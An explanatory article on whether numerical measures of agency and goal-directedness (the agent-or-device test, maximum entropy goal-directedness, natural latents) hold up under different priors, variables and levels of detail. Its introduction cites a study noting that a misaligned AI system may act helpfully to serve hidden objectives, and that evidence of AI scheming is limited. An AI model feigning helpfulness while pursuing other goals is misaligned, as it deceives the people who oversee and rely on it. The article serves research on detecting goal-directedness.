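# Robustness and invariance checks for numerical measures of agency and abstraction

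## Agency scores, abstractions and the choices behind them

An agency measure is a rule that takes a model or a record of a system's behaviour and returns a number for how agent-like or goal-directed the system is. The system can be an animal, a thermostat, a company or a computer program. An analyst uses the number to classify the system as, for example, an "agent" or a "device". A device is a system that the analyst describes directly by its input-output rule, without mentioning a goal. Related measures, called abstraction measures, pick the few concepts that best summarise some data from all those an observer might use to describe it.

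Numerical measures of agency and abstraction both depend on choices the analyst makes before computing anything. Robustness and invariance checks test whether a result comes from those choices or from the system itself. AI researchers have a practical reason to run these checks. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a system with misaligned objectives may behave helpfully because doing so serves those objectives, so good performance becomes weaker evidence of what a system pursues as systems grow more capable. The same study describes the evidence for deliberate scheming by AI systems as limited, often anecdotal and hard to interpret without controls.

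Two agency measures, from 2018 and 2024, turn the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" into quite different calculations. The intentional stance is the practice of predicting what a thing will do by attributing beliefs and goals to it.

### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to compare two hypotheses that could explain a system's behaviour. The data are a record of the system's inputs and outputs at each step. A hypothesis's likelihood is the probability of that record if the hypothesis is true, and its prior is the probability the analyst gives it before seeing the behaviour. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescales the products so that they add up to one.

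On the device side stands a large collection of input-output rules, each with a weight. Averaging their likelihoods by weight gives the likelihood of "device" as a whole:

M_device = Σ w_d × P(outputs | inputs, rule d)

On the agent side each hypothesis starts from a goal. A utility function expresses the goal by attaching a number to each course of events, higher for better. From the utility function follows a policy, which is a rule, perhaps involving chance, for picking each action in light of everything that has happened up to then. The modelled agent takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The analyst does not know ε in advance, so the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1. A clumsy agent therefore still counts as an agent, at some cost in likelihood. Averaging once more over the possible goals gives M_agent,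 and with even prior odds the output is

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_device + M_agent)

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a gridworld, a simulated floor plan of square cells, where a yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices react only to the kind of cell ahead (wall, empty, or one of the four colours) and to their own last move. This gives 6 × 4 = 24 situations with four possible responses in each, so there are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules. The calculation avoids going through them one by one by keeping a tally of responses for each situation. After n visits that all produced the same response, it gives that response a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4) on the next visit. Each response therefore starts with a probability of 1/4 in a new situation, and a repeated response soon becomes easy to predict.

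Each modelled agent has the goal of reaching one of four balloons. If all T moves in a run are best moves towards a particular balloon, averaging over ε gives the run a likelihood of 1/(T + 1) under that goal. This likelihood is halved for each step at which two moves were equally good.

In one run the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon. Whole sequences of moves have tiny likelihoods, so Orseau and colleagues report the negative natural logarithm of the likelihood, in nats. A lower score means a better prediction, and a difference of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. The device mixture scores 18.16 on this run, a probability of about 1 in 77 million for this exact sequence. The agent mixture scores 11.31, or about 1 in 82,000. Only the difference between the scores matters, and here it is 6.85 nats, which makes the odds about 940 to 1 in favour of "agent". With even priors,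 P(agent | behaviour) is therefore roughly 0.999. When the triangle instead runs in circles for 25 steps, the device mixture scores 18.01 and the agent mixture 37.48, which favours "device" by a much wider margin.

Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability. It depends on the observer's background knowledge, so two observers could reach different figures from the same run.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

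*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as how much better than chance one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a goal. MEG involves no comparison with devices.

These measures use a causal model, which consists of a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and a probability table for each variable given its direct causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, such a model predicts the effects of interventions on a system and gives probabilities for what would have happened if things had been different. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) uses smoke and fire to show how intervening differs from observing. Seeing smoke raises the probability of fire, but making smoke with a smoke machine need not.

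In the running example, a block of cheese lies to a mouse's left or right with equal probability (variable S), the mouse moves towards the cheese or away from it (D), and it gets the cheese or does not (T). The analyst chooses D as the decision variable, where the mouse supposedly exercises its choice, and T as the target variable, which the supposed goal concerns. The analyst completes the hypothesis with a utility function on T that assigns +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.

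A goal alone does not say how well the mouse will pursue it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility that some policy could attain, and for each level they take the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one that still attains it. (Entropy measures unpredictability. It is zero for a certain choice and ln 2, about 0.69 nats, for the toss of a fair coin.) Taking the most random policy keeps out any assumption that the goal does not call for. All these policies together form the maximum entropy policy set Π_U, and the score of the system's actual policy π is

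MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π′(D | Pa_D) − ln(1/|D|) ) ]

The sum runs over the decision variables, Pa_D is whatever the decision can depend on (for the mouse, where the cheese lies), and |D| is the number of options. E_π is an average over what the system actually does. The first logarithm is high when the model policy π′ gave a high probability to the action taken. The second logarithm is the score for uniform guessing, and the maximum selects the model policy that predicts best.

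A mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 has an average utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In a problem this small, every policy in Π_U has the form "go towards the cheese with probability p", so we only need to find the p that best predicts this mouse. With p = 0.9, the expected log probability is 0.8 ln 0.9 + 0.2 ln 0.1 = −0.54. With p = 0.8, it is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and no other value does better. Uniform guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese is perfectly predictable with p = 1, which gives an expected log probability of zero and a score of 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice.

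A score of 0.19 nats from one move is weak evidence, because the goal hypothesis makes the mouse's behaviour about 1.2 times as probable as guessing does. Over ten independent trials, the evidence would add up to 1.9 nats on average, or odds of about 7 to 1.

In problems with many steps, MacDermott and colleagues search for the best model policy numerically. In the standard step-by-step problems they treat, the policies in Π_U differ only in a parameter β, which sets how strongly a policy favours actions with high utility (for the 0.8 mouse, β = ln 2). Their algorithm adjusts β until the model policy earns the same average utility as the real one. If the analyst knows the target variable but not the utility function, MEG is the highest score over all utility functions of that target. For the cheese, there are effectively three such functions to try, in which the mouse prefers cheese, prefers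 its absence, or is indifferent. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, even against the utility function that rewards getting it, because Π_U includes the policies that reliably miss. A record of past behaviour can stand in for the system's policy, but the analyst must still be able to run other policies in the environment and see what they would have led to.

MEG and the agent-or-device probability test the agent explanation against different alternatives. Suppose the mouse has a simple reflex, "turn towards the smell". A device mixture that includes smell among its inputs would predict that mouse very well, so the probability might favour "device". MEG still gives the mouse the full 0.69, because its only alternative is random guessing.

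### What an abstraction measure selects

An abstraction measure returns concepts in the form of latent variables, which are quantities that a model introduces to explain the data but that the data do not show directly. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the example of a die of unknown bias. The bias never appears in the record of rolls, but it accounts for everything the rolls have in common, and an observer who knows it learns nothing more about later rolls from earlier ones. Similarly, the temperature of a gas in equilibrium replaces the positions and velocities of its molecules with one number. This is an example of coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer, broader states. An abstraction measure gives each candidate latent variable an error, such as the amount of dependence it leaves unexplained between parts of the data, and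 selects candidates whose errors are near zero. Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents have to pass two tests of this kind. Levine questions whose concepts are being recovered from a model, since two models could make identical predictions with quite different internal variables.

### The modeling choices

A modeling choice is anything the analyst must fix before computing a measure, and a complete set of these choices is a frame. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that a system has agency only relative to a frame, because each of four conditions essential to agency is relative to one. The paper does not rigorously define a frame.

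| Measure | Modeling choice | How it could alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or device | Prior odds between "agent" and "device" (even, in the gridworld) | An analyst who was nearly certain of "device" beforehand could keep that verdict after the straight run. |
| Agent or device | What a device can react to (the cell ahead and the last move) | A device rule with access to a map could imitate goal pursuit and close the gap. |
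| Agent or device | The goals on the list (four balloons) | With the magenta balloon off the list, the straight run becomes a poor attempt at some other goal. |
| Agent or device | How agents pursue goals (mostly best actions, one goal throughout) | A system that switches goals halfway looks inept, and "device" may win. |
| Agent or device | The boundary of the system | The experimenter can dictate the triangle's moves, so a boundary that takes in the experimenter changes what the verdict is about. |
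| MEG | Decision and target variables | The mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 for the target "gets the cheese" and 0 for the target "ends up on the left". |
| MEG | Level of detail | The ceiling is 0.69 nats for a choice between two options and 1.39 for a choice among four, so a finer description leaves room for a higher score. |
| MEG | Permitted utility functions | If utility can attach to the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the top score. |
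| MEG | The situations the system meets | Two almost identical policies can score far apart if one early difference sends them into different surroundings. |
| Abstraction | Which observations to include | A concept that explains only omitted data cannot turn up. |
| Abstraction | How to split the observations into parts | A single roll barely hints at a die's bias, while a batch of a thousand rolls nearly fixes it. |
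| Abstraction | Tolerance for error | A strict tolerance may leave no concept standing, and a loose one may let in several. |

Whether something counts as an agent can depend entirely on which goals are permitted. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, note that every variable in a causal model is an agent if constant utility functions are allowed. A stone assigned equal utility for every outcome behaves optimally whatever happens to it. This attribution makes no false predictions, but also no informative ones, so they reserve "non-trivial agent" for a variable whose way of responding changes when the workings of the rest of the model change.

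Goals can also be more or less specific. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, contrast the goal of winning a tennis match with the goals of winning it by a certain margin or within a certain time. The same match can fit all of these goals. Observing more behaviour helps to identify the goal, but only up to a point. Levine notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world. A mouse that heads away from the cheese may dislike cheese, or it may like cheese and be wrong about where the cheese is.

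An analyst's choice of boundary and level of detail affects which component or system they credit with a goal. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. The critic tries to predict the reward that an action will bring, and the actor picks actions for which the critic predicts a high reward. The actor's objective is the critic's prediction and the critic's objective is accuracy, so neither component maximises the true reward. But when the pair is modelled as a single decision-maker, it does effectively maximise the true reward.

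### Four kinds of check

Analysts can run a sensitivity analysis, recomputing a score under a range of priors, variables or levels of detail to see whether the verdict changes. They can require invariance, which means that the measure must give the same output when the description changes in a specified way, such as rewriting the mouse's utilities of +1 and −1 as 100 and 0. They can test the measure on control systems for which the correct result is already known. A sound measure should find no agency in a negative control and should find agency, or a known difference, in a positive control. Analysts can also compare observers, checking whether people or machines with different models of the same data arrive at the same abstractions.

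## Varying the prior and the model of behaviour

A sensitivity analysis of the agent-or-device probability can vary three inputs: the prior odds of "agent" against "device", the weights on goals in the agent mixture and on input-output rules in the device mixture, and the behaviour model. The behaviour model describes how a goal-seeker acts, including how often it errs and whether it changes its goal.

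### Prior odds that would reverse a verdict

In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × e^gap

The gap is the device score minus the agent score. For the straight run to the magenta balloon it is 6.85 nats, so an analyst would need prior odds of more than about 940 to 1 in favour of "device" to reach the opposite verdict, which is a prior probability of "agent" below about 0.1%. If the analyst requires a probability of at least 95% (odds of 19 to 1) before saying "agent", prior odds of about 50 to 1 in favour of "device" are enough to block that verdict.

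An analyst who reports these reversal odds does not have to defend a particular prior, since readers can compare the figure with their own. In another run by Orseau and colleagues, the triangle takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the fastest route takes 36. The device mixture scores 83.53 and the agent mixture 72.04, so the reversal odds are about 98,000 to 1. This run with detours is much stronger evidence of agency than the straight one. Orseau and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon, which makes up for the detours.

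Prior odds enter the calculation only once, while the gap can grow with every step, so two analysts who disagree only about the prior odds will eventually reach the same verdict, provided that one mixture keeps predicting better than the other. If they disagree about what goes into the mixtures, they may never reach the same verdict, however many steps they observe.

### Weights within each mixture

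A goal with weight w adds at most −ln w nats to the agent score. With four equally weighted balloons, this penalty is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If an analyst instead lists 4,000 equally weighted goals, and only the magenta balloon fits the straight run, the penalty rises to ln 4,000, or 8.29 nats. The extra 6.9 nats eliminate the gap, although the triangle has made the same moves.

The prior in the device model can be varied similarly. The gridworld's tally rule gives a response probability (n + 1)/(n + 4) after n identical responses, so five identical responses in one situation have a total log loss of 4.03 nats. An analyst who believes that devices are nearly always consistent could use (n + 0.1)/(n + 0.4) instead. Every response still starts at 1/4, but the probability of a repeated response rises much faster, and the total log loss falls to 1.92 nats. In a run with four such situations, the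 device score would improve by more than 8 nats.

### A run that changes goal halfway

The behaviour model can matter far more than either of these. In one run, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. A model of a goal-seeker with one fixed goal predicts this run very badly, because the opening moves are mistakes if the goal is the green balloon and the closing moves are mistakes if it is the other one.

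Orseau and colleagues therefore also tried a goal-seeker that can switch goals. At step t it keeps its current goal with probability t/(t + 1) and otherwise draws a goal afresh from the starting weights, so switching becomes less likely as the run goes on. Allowing switches carries only a small penalty in log-probability, even if the system never switches. The probability of never switching in T steps is at least ½ × ⅔ × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1), so the penalty is at most ln(T + 1), or 3.9 nats for a run of 50 steps. The penalty for a switch at step 30 is about ln 31 + ln 4, or 4.8 nats.

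| Agent model | Agent score | Device score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 92.14 | 64.49 | About 1 trillion to 1 for "device" |
| Can switch goals | 30.30 | 64.49 | About 700 trillion to 1 for "agent" |
| Equal average of the two | 31.00 | 64.49 | About 350 trillion to 1 for "agent" |

One choice in the behaviour model changes the agent score by almost 62 nats and reverses an overwhelmingly supported conclusion. No defensible prior odds could do the same. The switching model also replaces the average over all error rates with an average over 50 evenly spaced rates, but this change is too small to explain the difference.

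The last row of the table comes from averaging likelihoods:

−ln(½ e^−30.30 + ½ e^−92.14) ≈ 30.30 + ln 2 ≈ 31.00

The fixed-goal model contributes almost nothing to the sum, so the average is about half the switching model's likelihood. The log-likelihood is therefore ln 2, or 0.69 nats, lower than if the analyst had known in advance to use the switching model. Even a weight of one in a million on the switching model would lower it by only 13.8 nats and leave "agent" well ahead.

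Averaging of this kind enlarges the model family. An analyst could instead require agreement, and say "agent" only if every behaviour model on the list leads to that verdict. For the goal-switching run, the enlarged family yields "agent", while requiring agreement yields no verdict. Enlarging the family protects against having left out the right model, and a poor model in the mixture does little harm. Requiring agreement shows how much the verdict depends on one assumption, but it also lets any model on the list block the verdict, however badly that model predicts.

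Enlarging the family of models is fair only if the analyst does it for both goal-seekers and devices. Adding a model to one side can lower that side's score by at most a few nats but can raise it by a very large amount. An analyst who keeps adding new kinds of goal-seeker but lets the devices use only the cell ahead and their last move will therefore tend to find agents. Orseau and colleagues had a reason to add the switching model that did not depend on this run, because earlier research on how people infer goals had found that people often change goals partway. However, they did not give the devices a comparable addition, such as a memory of more than one move.

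### Universal priors

Some theorists hope to avoid hand-picking weights by using Solomonoff's prior, which covers every device that a computer program can express. It gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. If a 20-bit program predicts a system's behaviour well, the weighted mixture of all programs scores at most 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats, worse than that program. Orseau and colleagues describe this prior as an optimal choice for the device side if one ignores the limits of computation.

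However, the length of a program depends on the language, or more formally on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine changes the length of the shortest program for any given data by at most a constant, roughly the length of an interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs. The constant does not depend on the data, so it matters less as the record grows.

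For a short record, the length of the interpreter can matter more than everything else. The 6.85-nat gap in the straight run corresponds to 9.9 bits, little more than one character of ordinary text. The switching agent's 34-nat lead is only 49 bits, or about six characters, and a typical interpreter is much longer than that. Two analysts who both use a universal prior could therefore reach opposite verdicts on either run. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the same problem for prediction. When Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence of zeros and ones that follows a fixed rule, the length of the shortest program for the sequence limits the number of errors. If that program is longer than the sequence so far, the limit allows every prediction to be wrong.

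A universal prior over devices also blurs the measure's distinction between agents and devices. One device program contains a planning routine and a slot for a goal, so any agent can be rewritten as a device. The evidence can therefore never favour the agent hypothesis by more than the description length of that routine, however long the record of behaviour is.

The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002, addresses this problem by counting a program's running time as well as its length. In one version, doubling the running time lowers a program's weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A device that secretly plans many moves ahead is slow, so it gets less weight. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Leike and Hutter, 2016) proves that a predictor using this version does nearly as well as Solomonoff's on data that a fast program can generate,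 with error bounds worse only by a logarithmic factor. But computing the prior exactly can take doubly exponential time, so in practice an analyst would have to approximate it.

Orseau and colleagues point out that using the speed prior for devices creates a new imbalance. The device side is now penalised for computation but the agent side is not penalised for planning, so any system that can be described as an agent may end up looking like one. They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on goals, for example a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ for a goal that takes ℓ bits to describe. For a 20-bit goal, this adds 13.9 nats to the agent score, twice the gap in the straight run. They give no derivation for the factor of 2, and a factor of 3 would add another 13.9 nats. The heavier penalty is also an odd correction, because it grows with the length of the goal, whereas the unpenalised computation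 depends on how hard the goal is to plan for. For example, "win at go" is a very short goal that takes an enormous amount of planning.

### Priors that evidence does not correct

Leike and Hutter studied how a bad choice of the universal Turing machine that defines the prior affects AIXI, a theoretical agent that assigns a universal prior to all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Their "dogmatic prior" can be built for any computable policy. It assigns a high probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects more than some small reward from doing so. Since it never deviates, it never sees evidence against this environment, and the probability it assigns to the environment doesn't change.

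Legg-Hutter intelligence scores a policy by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same machine as the measure. Leike and Hutter proved that with a different machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and that any computable policy, including "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

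The same constructions affect agency measures through the beliefs an analyst attributes to the modelled agent. Leike and Hutter showed that when only a finite number of steps count, every policy has a universal prior under which its actions are the only optimal ones. An analyst who can choose the agent's prior freely can therefore describe any behaviour as optimal pursuit of reward. The gridworld calculation avoids this because it assumes the goal-seeker knows the map.

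Such priors are hard to exclude as unnatural. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the chosen machine and some reference machine each be able to imitate the other with a short interpreter. Someone still has to choose the reference machine, and the requirement is weaker than it sounds, because for a reward threshold of 0.01 the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to imitate the reference machine. Markus Müller had earlier tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution.

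*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding an exploration method to AIXI can alleviate the problem. An analyst measuring agency can similarly move the magenta balloon or block the corridor and watch what the triangle does, since observing its undisturbed behaviour for longer may never distinguish between the hypotheses.

### Bounds over a class of priors

Robust Bayesian analysis accepts that no single prior is right. The analyst specifies a class of priors, computes the posterior probability under each, and reports the lowest and highest values. A common choice is the ε-contamination class (its ε has nothing to do with the error rate above):

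π = (1 − ε) π₀ + ε q, for any q in Q

Here π₀ is the analyst's best single prior, ε is the share of it that might be wrong, and Q is the set of priors that could replace that share. In *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, Berger and Berliner (1986) studied the range of posterior probabilities that results.

In the straight run, with even odds as π₀ and ε = 0.1, the prior probability of "agent" ranges from 0.45 to 0.55 if q can only move weight between the existing agent and device mixtures. The posterior probability then lies between 0.9987 and 0.9991, so the verdict looks very secure.

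Now let Q contain every possible prior. One of them puts all its weight on a device rule that dictates exactly the moves the triangle made. This rule has a likelihood of 1, against about 1 in 82,000 for the agent mixture. With a tenth of the total weight, it pulls the probability of "agent" down to about 0.00006. An equally tailor-made goal-seeker pushes the probability up to practically 1. The bounds are now uninformative, although ε and the range of prior probabilities for "agent" are unchanged. Statisticians call this widening of the range by data "dilation", and *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) treats it as a form of instability.

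The contrast reflects a general result. According to *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), the same method gives robust conclusions when the priors in the class differ in only a few adjustable numbers, but brittle ones when the analyst fixes a few features of the prior and leaves everything else free. The choice of Q can therefore make the bounds narrow or wide, and a reader needs to know Q to interpret them.

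A simpler class of priors limits the prior odds directly. If they range from 100 to 1 against "agent" to 100 to 1 in favour, the posterior odds in favour of "agent" for the straight run range from about 9 to 1 to about 94,000 to 1. This is the reversal-odds calculation in another form, and it does not change the contents of either mixture.

### Running every combination

Multiverse analysis can test any type of analysis choice, including those that are hard to express as a prior. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed running an analysis on every data set that reasonable processing choices could produce. Their example was a published study which reported that the link between women's fertility and their religiosity differed between single women and women in relationships. Five processing choices, such as which days of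 the cycle count as fertile, gave 120 consistent combinations for the study's first experiment. The published combination had a p-value of 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 combinations had a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A multiverse analysis reports the whole spread of results and a grid showing which choices produced which result. The grid is often more useful than the spread. For social attitudes in the second experiment, 49% of 210 combinations were significant, but the results depended heavily on how the analysis classified women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect was robustly significant when the analysis counted them as single and robustly non-significant when it counted them as being in a relationship. Steegen and colleagues recommend fixing this sort of problem at its source, in this case by asking a clearer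 question.

The goal-switching run would give a similar grid if three prior odds (even, a million to one for "agent", and a million to one for "device") were combined with the two behaviour models. All three analyses with a fixed goal would return "device", and all three with switching would return "agent". Since the prior odds don't change the result, the analyst should spend the remaining effort finding out whether systems of this type change goals.

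In *Specification Curve* (2015; published version 2020), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson list all the analyses they consider valid and not redundant, plot the estimates in order of size, and mark the choices behind each one. They then test whether the curve as a whole could have arisen by chance. They applied this to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, and 37 of 1,728 specifications gave a significant result. To see how many to expect if names had no effect, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and reran all the specifications each time. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffles, so the real result could easily have arisen by chance. By contrast, in a field experiment that used fictitious résumés, 85 of 90 specifications showed significantly fewer callbacks for applicants with distinctively Black names, and fewer than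 1 in 500 shuffles produced at least that many significant results.

An analyst could apply this test to an agency measure if they have something suitable to shuffle. In the gridworld, they could place the balloons in random cells, keep the triangle's moves unchanged, and recompute every score. A real goal-seeker should score far better with the true layout than with most of the random ones. The test assumes that the balloons could just as well have been in any of those cells.

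### How the choice of range can bias the result

The choice of which analyses to include in the multiverse can determine the outcome. If the grid for the goal-switching run included only fixed-goal models, the result would be "device" at every prior and would look perfectly robust. If the analyst added two more switching models with slightly different switching rates, the result would probably be "agent" in nine of twelve analyses. Neither count is evidence about whether the triangle had a goal. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman (2026), in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, warn against this "illusion of probability", in which readers take the most frequent result to be the most likely one. They also discuss treating every result in the multiverse as possible, however rare, but this makes sense only if every included analysis is justified.

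A few unjustified options can make most of the analyses in a multiverse unsound. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) consider five choices with two options each, where only one option in each pair is sound. Only one of the 32 resulting analyses (3%) is then sound. With three options per choice, the share drops to 0.4%. They recommend combining options in one multiverse only where there is good reason to think them equivalent, and treating the analysis as exploratory where nobody knows whether they are equivalent.

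Experts may not agree on which options are sound. Rohrer and colleagues describe two specification-curve analyses of the same three data sets on teenagers' well-being and their use of digital technology. One team concluded that any association was small. The other disputed some of the first team's choices, looked specifically at girls and social media, and found a substantial negative association. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that different experts will draw up different lists. Their method can separate disagreements about which analyses are valid from differences that arise because each side reported only a few analyses.

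Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) add in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis for several disciplines, that options which are defensible separately may be indefensible together. For example, it is reasonable to use a speed prior, which penalises devices for computation, and to let a modelled agent plan perfectly, but combining the two favours "agent" almost automatically. Short, Breznau and colleagues also advise researchers to preregister the multiverse and the reasoning behind it. For an agency measure, this would mean fixing the goals, the device inputs and the error models before computing any scores.

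## Varying the variables, the boundary and the level of detail

Prior odds are a single number, so an analyst can calculate how far they would have to move to change the verdict. Sets of variables don't fall on a single scale, so the analyst has to list the sets that a reasonable modeler might use, recompute the score for each, and see whether the conclusion holds across the list.

### Two mice and two targets

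Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the analyst records each move as "left" or "right". One mouse always goes left, and the other goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The scores below, in nats, are calculated from the definition of MEG, with the maximum taken over all utility functions of the target.

| Policy | Target: own move | Target: gets the cheese | Target: both |
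|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

If the target is the mouse's own move, every model policy has the form "go left with probability q", wherever the cheese is. Setting q = 1 predicts the always-left mouse perfectly, but no value of q predicts the cheese-seeking mouse better than guessing, because that mouse goes left half the time overall. If the target is the cheese, every model policy has the form "go towards the cheese with probability p", and no value of p predicts the always-left mouse better than guessing. The ranking of the two mice reverses, although their behaviour has not changed.

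If the target includes both variables, a utility function can assign a separate value to each combination of move and outcome, which is enough to model any policy in this small problem. The score becomes 0.69 minus the entropy of the mouse's move given the cheese's location, so it measures only how predictable the mouse is. Adding variables to the target can never lower a score, because a utility function need not depend on them.

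How the analyst codes the move also matters. Recording it as "towards" or "away" makes the column for the mouse's move identical to the column for the cheese, even though anyone who knows where the cheese is can translate between the two codings.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. They see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs, because any deterministic policy gets the top score when its own actions are the target. The score will be misleadingly low if a policy is strongly directed at something nobody thought to measure. Sometimes the target should include things the system cannot influence. For example, a system that follows instructions pursues different outcomes under different instructions, so MEG captures its full goal-directedness only if the target includes the instruction.

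A binary variable and a fine-grained one can give different scores. Suppose a mouse can go to any of four squares and always picks the second. With the exact square as the target, it scores ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If the target records only whether the mouse ended up in the left or right half, the best model policy splits its probability evenly between the two left squares, and the score falls to 0.69. A second mouse that picks at random between the two left squares scores 0.69 with either target, so with the coarser target the scores no longer distinguish the two mice.

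MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret MEG as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness. On this reading, the always-left mouse's score of 0 means that the cheese provides no evidence of a goal, though the mouse may still have one.

### A fixed goal and a searched-for goal

The same issue arises when the analyst fixes the utility function in advance. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of carrying it one square further up than intended. The agent receives +10 on a goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

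One experiment enlarged the goal region from one square to four and computed an optimal policy for each size. It then scored each policy twice, once with the actual reward as the utility function and once with a utility function found by a small neural network.

| Goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Score for the goal found by search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
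| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With four goal squares instead of one, the score for the actual reward halves, while the score for the goal found by search hardly changes. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a larger goal region is easier to reach, so more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. But the optimal policy still heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares is harder to satisfy and predicts the policy much better than the actual reward does.

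The gap was even larger for a policy that took a random action 10% of the time. It scored 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the goal found by search. An analyst who tested only the designer's stated goal would have found little evidence that this policy was goal-directed, even though another goal predicts its behavior well.

### A consistency test for tables of scores

Some comparisons in a table of scores can only go one way. Suppose a set of variables M screens off the decisions D from the target T, which means that once the analyst knows M, the decisions provide no further information about T. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in this case

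MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_M(D)

The proof converts any utility function on T into one on M, by giving each value of M the average utility it leads to:

U_M(m) = Σ_t P(t | m) × U_T(t)

Every policy then has the same average utility under both functions, so the most random policy that attains a given average is also the same. Every model policy available for T is therefore available for M, and the maximum over M's larger collection cannot be lower than the maximum over T's.

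If a mouse's reward depends only on the final positions of mouse and cheese, the mouse must score at least as high for those positions as for the reward. Similarly, an agent that is goal-directed towards some outcome next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow's state of the world, if tomorrow's state screens off its actions from that outcome. Analysts therefore don't have to follow a system's effects indefinitely to find evidence of a goal.

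The proof of this rule requires P(t | m) to be the same for every policy, which isn't true in the table of two mice when M is the move alone. After going left, the always-left mouse has a 50% chance of getting the cheese, while the cheese-seeking mouse has an 80% chance. The cheese-seeking mouse can therefore score 0 for its move and 0.19 for the cheese, even though it affects the outcome only through its move. If M also includes the cheese's location, M determines the outcome whatever the policy. The always-left mouse then scores 0.69 for M and the cheese-seeking mouse scores 0.19, and both satisfy the inequality.

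An analyst can apply this test to every pair of target sets that meets the condition. A violation means there was an error in the calculation, such as a search that stopped too early. A closely related violation occurred in CliffWorld. The best score over a class of utility functions cannot be lower than the score for one member of the class, and a neural network of that size should represent the actual reward very closely. Yet with one goal square, the search reached only 34.3, against 37.8 for the actual reward. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search can get stuck and guarantees only a lower bound. The differences of up to 3.3 nats within the search column are therefore too small to interpret.

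### Finding agents by intervention

MEG requires the analyst to say which variables are decisions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead infers this from experiments. Roughly, it defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A profit-maximising firm qualifies because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe doesn't, since it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

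Their method pairs each variable with a mechanism variable, which specifies how that variable depends on its causes. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three. It chooses left or right, but ice makes it slip the wrong way with probability 0.25, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The slip rate, the cheese probability and the mouse's rule for choosing are all mechanisms. The experimenter changes one mechanism while holding the others fixed, gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and checks whether its rule is different. If the cheese probability drops to 0.1, the best choice switches from right to left. It also switches if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slips the wrong way.

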